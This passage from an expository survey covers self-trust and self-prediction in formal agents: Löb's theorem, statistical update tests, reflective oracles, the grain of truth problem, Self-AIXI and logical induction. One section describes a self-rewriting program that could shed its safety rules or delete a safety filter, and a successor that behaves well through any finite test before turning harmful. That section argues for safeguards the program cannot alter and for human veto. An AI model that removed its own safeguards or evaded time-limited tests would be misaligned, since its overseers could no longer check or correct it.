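Probabilistic reasoning may avoid the obstacle, since Löb's theorem concerns proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility preserve their properties in their successors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* likewise considers it plausible that a reasoner whose estimates remain open to revision could trust itself. (Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, is another approach of this kind.)

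*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof for each update with a statistical test. The user sets a limit on the risk of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement, and the method divides this risk among the updates. With a limit of 5%, for example, the first update could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, down to about 0.005% for the tenth, so later updates need much stronger evidence. As with Moser and colleagues' gate, the guarantee covers only the score that the tests measure.

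Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a program that obtains its own text, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and rewrites itself based on that evaluation. Because the simulation always stops, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the evaluation. Löb's theorem doesn't apply either, because the program needs only approximate trust in its successor over the same T steps, not a proof that the successor's reasoning is sound.

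Testing a successor for T steps shows nothing about its behaviour after that. A successor that turns harmful only after a million steps passes any million-step test. If someone also shuts the successor down after T steps, the test covers its whole run, but only for the inputs tested.

If the program simulates a copy that follows the same instructions, the copy also begins by simulating itself. After T steps, the copy hasn't reached the point where it would rewrite itself, so the program can't find out in advance which rewrite it will choose.

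Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program that can rewrite all of its own text can eventually turn itself into any program, including ones without its original safety rules. They conclude that safety limits must be stored where the program can't change them, and that people must be able to veto its changes to itself. The filter that Melo and colleagues propose needs the same protection, because its guarantee no longer holds once a successor can delete it.

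## Self-prediction that succeeds by randomising

Swapping "yes" and "no" has no fixed point, because it changes both answers. If a prediction can instead be any probability p between 0 and 1, the swap turns p into 1 − p, which has a fixed point at 1/2. Economists used such fixed points in the 1950s to show that public forecasts can come true. Similar reasoning shows that programs that predict in probabilities can correctly predict programs that react to the prediction, including themselves.

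### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied whether a published economic forecast can be correct when people change their behaviour after reading it. In a separate paper that year, Herbert Simon studied the same question for election polls. All three concluded that when people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true if published.

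Suppose a pollster finds privately that a candidate will get 66% of the vote. If the pollster publishes this, some of the candidate's supporters will think she has already won and stay at home. Let f(x) = 0.78 − 0.3x be her share of the vote after a published forecast of x. Publishing 66% then gives her 58.2%, and publishing 58.2% would give her 60.5%. A forecast is correct only if x = 0.78 − 0.3x, so the pollster should publish 0.78/1.3 = 60%.

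A correct forecast exists for every continuous f with values between 0 and 1. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so it equals 0 for some x from 0 to 1. For forecasts made up of several numbers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result. The argument doesn't show what f is, and in practice the pollster may find that very hard to work out.

If reactions are abrupt, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate gets 40% after any forecast above 50%, and 60% after any other forecast. The electorate then behaves like the two-lamp machine. Real electorates are probably smoother, because different voters change their minds at different forecasts. If f never jumps by more than 0.1 percentage points, some forecast will be within 0.1 points of the result.

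Several different forecasts can also be correct. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it will, and called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that when a forecaster announces that a share x of depositors will withdraw their money, a share 3x² − 2x³ do so. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% are then all correct. The forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although the choice determines whether the bank survives.

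### An oracle that may answer at random

Programs usually switch abruptly between doing one thing after "yes" and another after "no". Randomness can make the change gradual. If a program receives "yes" with probability a and always outputs the opposite of what it receives, it outputs "yes" with probability 1 − a, which varies continuously with a.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use this to let programs reason about each other. They start with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's source code. If each could predict the other, no pair of choices would be stable, because the loser would always have chosen differently. If each tries to do so by running the other's code, neither finishes,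 as with Scriven's predictor and contrary agent. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can't in general answer questions about programs that use that same oracle.

A reflective oracle does answer such questions. The programs it covers can call the oracle and toss coins with any rational probability of heads. A query (M, p) asks whether program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. Let P(M) be the probability that M outputs 1 when it has access to the oracle. An oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every rational p from 0 to 1 and every program M that halts with probability 1 and outputs 0 or 1:

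- If P(M) > p, the oracle answers "yes" with probability 1.
- If P(M) < p, the oracle answers "no" with probability 1.

If P(M) = p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of "yes". It makes a fresh random choice for each call, even if the query is repeated.

A program can use such an oracle to find P(M) to any desired precision. Suppose P(M) is 0.7. The oracle answers "yes" for p = 1/2, "no" for 3/4, "yes" for 5/8 and "yes" for 11/16, so after four queries P(M) is known to lie between 0.6875 and 0.75. Each further query halves the interval. If a query uses p = P(M) exactly, either answer leaves P(M) at one end of the interval, so the search still converges to it.

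### The contrary program and the oracle

By the recursion theorem, there is a program C that queries the oracle on whether P(C), its own probability of outputting 1, is greater than 1/2. C then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability a, then P(C) = 1 − a.

If P(C) were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", so C would always output 0 and P(C) would be 0. If P(C) were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no" and P(C) would be 1. So P(C) must be 1/2, which requires a = 1/2. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin toss, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Other thresholds work the same way. If C asks about 0.8 instead of 1/2, it must output 1 with probability 0.8, and the oracle must answer "yes" 20% of the time.

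The oracle's answer about C is correct, but it gives less information than a halting decider would. Someone betting on C's next output learns from it only that the odds are even.

C must also be unable to predict the coin tosses. If the oracle tossed its coin once and reused the result for every query, C would always do the opposite, so P(C) would be 0 or 1 and the stored answer would be wrong. If the oracle tosses again for each query, the answer C receives is independent of the answer anyone else will receive.

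### Why a consistent oracle exists

A reflective oracle has to be right about infinitely many programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible by starting with a table that may be completely wrong. For every query the table lists a probability of "yes", and for every program a probability of outputting 1. They then define what counts as a valid revision of the table:

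1. For a query (M, p), the new probability of "yes" is 1 if the table gives M a probability above p, and 0 if it gives M a probability below p. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is valid.
2. For a program that has just halted with output 1 or 0, the new probability is 1 or 0 respectively.
3. For a program that is still running, the new probability is the table's value for the same program one step later. If the next step is a coin toss or a call to the oracle, the new probability is the average over the possible results.

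A table that is a valid revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. Brouwer's theorem can't show that such a table exists, because it requires each table to have exactly one revision. Kakutani's theorem allows several, as long as any average of valid revisions is also valid and the valid revisions don't change suddenly as the table varies. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

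We can draw the proof for the contrary program C as a graph, with the current value of a, the probability of "yes", on the horizontal axis and its revised value on the vertical axis. The graph is at height 1 to the left of 1/2, because C would then usually output 1, and at height 0 to the right. A value of a is consistent if the graph meets the diagonal there. If the oracle had to give a definite answer, the graph would jump from 1 to 0 and miss the diagonal. Allowing random answers adds a vertical line at 1/2, which crosses the diagonal at height 1/2.

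### Players who predict each other

An agent can also use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a program E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. It takes action 1 after "yes" and action 0 after "no". For example, if u(0) = 0.8 and u(1) = 0.6, the probability is 0.4, so the agent takes action 0. If u(0) = u(1), the oracle may answer at random, but the two actions are then equally good.

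These utilities can depend on what other agents with the same oracle do. In matching pennies, the first player does better with heads if the second is more likely to choose heads, and the second does better with heads if the first is more likely to choose tails. The only consistent solution is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that leads them to play it.

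They also show how to find part of an oracle by solving a game. Suppose n queries are about programs that each call the oracle at most B times, and only about those same n queries. Then the equilibria of a certain game with n(2B + 1) players give consistent answers to all n queries. The contrary program makes one call about one query, so three players are enough.

Since many games have several equilibria, there are many reflective oracles. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and care only that they both keep left or both keep right. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a fair coin. Different reflective oracles can lead the drivers to any of the three, and each oracle correctly predicts the drivers who use it. As with the bank forecasts, accuracy doesn't determine which oracle to use.

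### Approximating an oracle that no program can compute

The existence proof gives no method for calculating the oracle's answers, but Leike's thesis describes a search that approximates them. The search first lists all possible queries. At level k, it considers tables that cover only the first k queries and contain only multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It checks each table by running the programs in those queries for k steps and looking for contradictions. If a table passes, the search tries to extend it to level k + 1. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries a different table.

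Since a reflective oracle exists, rounding its probabilities gives a table at every level that passes the check, so the search can always continue. Each level has finitely many possible tables (25 at level 2 and about 10³⁰ at level 10), so the search can return to any given level only finitely often. The search's answer to each query therefore converges, and the limit is a reflective oracle.

This oracle is limit-computable, but nobody can tell from the search at a given moment whether it will later change its early answers. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which can be stopped at any time to get a preliminary answer. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe its precision as "arbitrary but unknown".

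No program can compute a reflective oracle with a known precision. Suppose a program could compute the oracle's probability of "yes" for any query to within 1/3. A contrary program could then compute this number for the query about itself and output 0 if it is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. This program tosses no coins, so its output is always the same and the oracle must give a definite answer about it. An error of 1/3 is too small to confuse a probability of 0 with a probability of 1, so the program's output contradicts that answer. The program C can't do this because it receives only the result of a toss, not the odds. C could estimate the odds by repeating the query, but the estimate would itself be random.

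Leike also proves that no single method can use every reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. The obvious method is to write a program M that runs some program r and then outputs 1, and ask the oracle whether P(M) is greater than 1/2. If r halts, the oracle must answer "yes". But the method fails because the oracle may also answer "yes" if r runs forever, since M then never outputs anything and the two conditions don't apply.

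A fuller definition partly restricts the answers about programs that may not halt. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer as if M output 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5, which amounts to dividing the remaining 20% between the two outputs in any proportion. For a program that never halts, the fixed probability can be anything from 0 to 1. Wyeth and colleagues point out that a reflective oracle can encode any probability distribution in such answers, so some reflective oracles aren't even limit-computable.

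### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other during a repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by the rules of probability, and does whatever seems best given those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if each initially gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who give every strategy in the class positive probability.

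It is easy to find a small class of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who expects the opponent to use one from the class. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if they both cooperate and 1/4 if they both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. The class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. But Leike notes that the class loses this property if it also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The class of all computable strategies doesn't work either, because a player who takes all of them into account is usually not computable, much like AIXI.

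Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with the class of all strategies that programs can compute using a particular reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. It also contains a predictor that takes the whole class into account, because a program can look up other programs' probabilities instead of running them, and the best strategies given these predictions, because a player can use the oracle to compare two actions. Calculating the actions' values more and more precisely wouldn't be enough, because it can never show that they are equal.

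In a known repeated game, players with such beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium. In an unknown game, they might never learn enough, because they may believe that exploring is too dangerous. For this case, Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts on it for a while and then picks again. With this method, the probability that a player's strategy is within any given margin of the best response tends to 1 in every computable game.

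Earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could work. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising strategy is reasonably likely to take. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a contrary strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about the t-th program in a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere in the list, and in the round matching its position, it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

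Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning can fail if payoffs change by tiny random amounts. Players have a reason to randomise only when two actions are exactly equally good, and random changes almost always break such ties. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle's answers about programs that never halt can make two actions exactly equal. This answers the objection, but the result then relies on exact ties and on oracle answers that correspond to no real behaviour.

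All the players must also use the same oracle. If one driver on the narrow road used an oracle that leads both to keep left, and the other used one that leads both to keep right, they would collide. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### Agents that predict their own actions

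Using one oracle for everything is more natural for an agent that predicts itself. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a self-predicting agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions, just as it predicts its environment, and chooses only its current one. For its predictions to be reliable, its own strategy should be among those it considers possible. Wyeth and colleagues prove that its strategy is among them if Self-AIXI considers the reflective class.

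An agent can predict itself consistently and still make bad decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and lets the agent collect a prize of 10, but the agent predicts that it would leave the prize behind, so it never buys a ticket and never discovers that it would have collected the prize. Catt and colleagues' argument that Self-AIXI becomes optimal assumes a limit on how much worse the agent's self-predictions can be after actions it doesn't normally take. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) report in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this assumption fails for predictors that consider all programs and give shorter ones more weight. They avoid the assumption by having the agent plan further ahead as time goes on.

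Meulemans and colleagues define a universe as a single program that generates both what the agent observes and what it does. Their embedded universal inductor (in the paper, a "reflective universal inductor") is a predictor that averages over all such universes, including those that look up the predictor's own forecasts. They prove that such a predictor exists, but they don't know whether it is unique. It avoids arbitrary answers about programs that never halt, but it has other restrictions.

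| | Reflective oracle | Embedded universal inductor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What programs can look up | The output probabilities of any program | The forecasts of one predictor |
| Programs that stop producing output | The oracle divides the missing probability arbitrarily | The missing probability doesn't count |
| Agents' initial beliefs | May differ | Must be the same |
| Planning | Can cover an infinite future | Covers a limited number of steps |

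The limit on planning arises because every program must fix the number of its queries before each new bit of output, without using the oracle to do so.

These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. If one of them plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects 3/4 from cooperating and 1/4 from defecting, so it cooperates. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents instead treat the other player's choice as fixed. Each can then gain 1/4 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect. Both kinds of agent can predict each other correctly, so correct prediction alone doesn't show which way of deciding is right.

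### Learning a rule that covers only part of the data

A predictor may have to learn a rule when much of its data follows none. Suppose every second bit of a sequence repeats the one before it, and the other bits are arbitrary. Solomonoff induction is an ideal prediction method that considers all programs that might have produced the data and favours short ones. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed that it can fail to learn even this rule, though a normalised version does learn it. In their example, the predictor's own forecasts determine the arbitrary bits.

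*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle learns every computable rule of this kind. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The predictor's hypotheses include this one, because programs with the oracle can look up the predictor's forecasts. The predictor's total loss can therefore exceed the hypothesis's loss by at most a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of the rule's description.

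Suppose this number is 20. The predictor and the hypothesis make the same forecasts on the arbitrary bits, so the whole difference comes from the repeated bits. If the predictor gives a repeated bit a probability of 0.5, it loses log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, so this can happen at most 20 times. If it gives a probability of 0.9, it loses about 0.15 bits, so this can happen at most 131 times. The probability it gives to the correct repeated bit must therefore tend to 1, whatever the other bits are.

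The result also covers rules that only limit a probability, such as "after a dry day, the chance of rain is between 10% and 30%". If the fixed number is again 20, then on average at most 693 of the predictor's forecasts will fall outside the permitted range by more than 0.1.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, so that in the long run about 70% of the events it gives a probability of about 70% happen. If each bit of a sequence is 1 when the predictor's probability of 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise, the forecasts must therefore tend to 1/2. If infinitely many of them were below 0.49, all the corresponding bits would be 1, and the predictor wouldn't be calibrated. The same argument rules out infinitely many forecasts above 0.51, and it works for any smaller margin. It follows that half the bits are 1s in the long run. Someone who always bet on the likelier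 bit would lose every time, but only because of differences between the forecasts and 1/2 that shrink towards zero.

No program with the oracle can generate this sequence, since the predictor would then learn it. Such a program can calculate the forecasts to any precision, but it can't always determine which side of 1/2 they are on.

### Logical induction

A computable predictor can handle self-reference in much the same way. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if false. The prices change daily, and the method must set them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

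The traders' purchases must vary continuously with the prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices each day at which the traders as a group can't make a profit. A program can find close enough approximations to these prices by searching, so logical induction is computable, although the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

Consider, for each day n, a statement that its own price on day n is below 1/2. If the price were below 0.48 on infinitely many days, the statements for those days would be true, and a trader could buy a share in each for less than 0.48 and later receive 1. The trader could make unlimited profits at little risk by waiting for each share to pay out before buying the next. If the price were above 0.52 on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. The same reasoning applies to any other margin around 1/2, so the price must tend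 to 1/2.

Here the last digits of the price replace the oracle's coin tosses. The price on each day is a definite number, so the statement is either true or false, and anyone who calculates the price exactly can find out which. For example, the statement is true if the price is 0.4999 and false if it is 0.5001. Traders can't exploit such small differences, because they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 1/2. The method can also treat its own future prices as largely reliable, despite Löb's theorem.

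The price of every statement converges, but no program can calculate in general how long this takes. The price of a provable statement tends to 1, and the price of a disprovable one to 0. If a program could calculate when each price would be within 1/4 of its limit, it could wait until then and sort the statements by whether their prices were above 1/2. This would separate all the provable statements from all the disprovable ones, and a diagonal argument shows that no program can do that for a consistent system with enough arithmetic.
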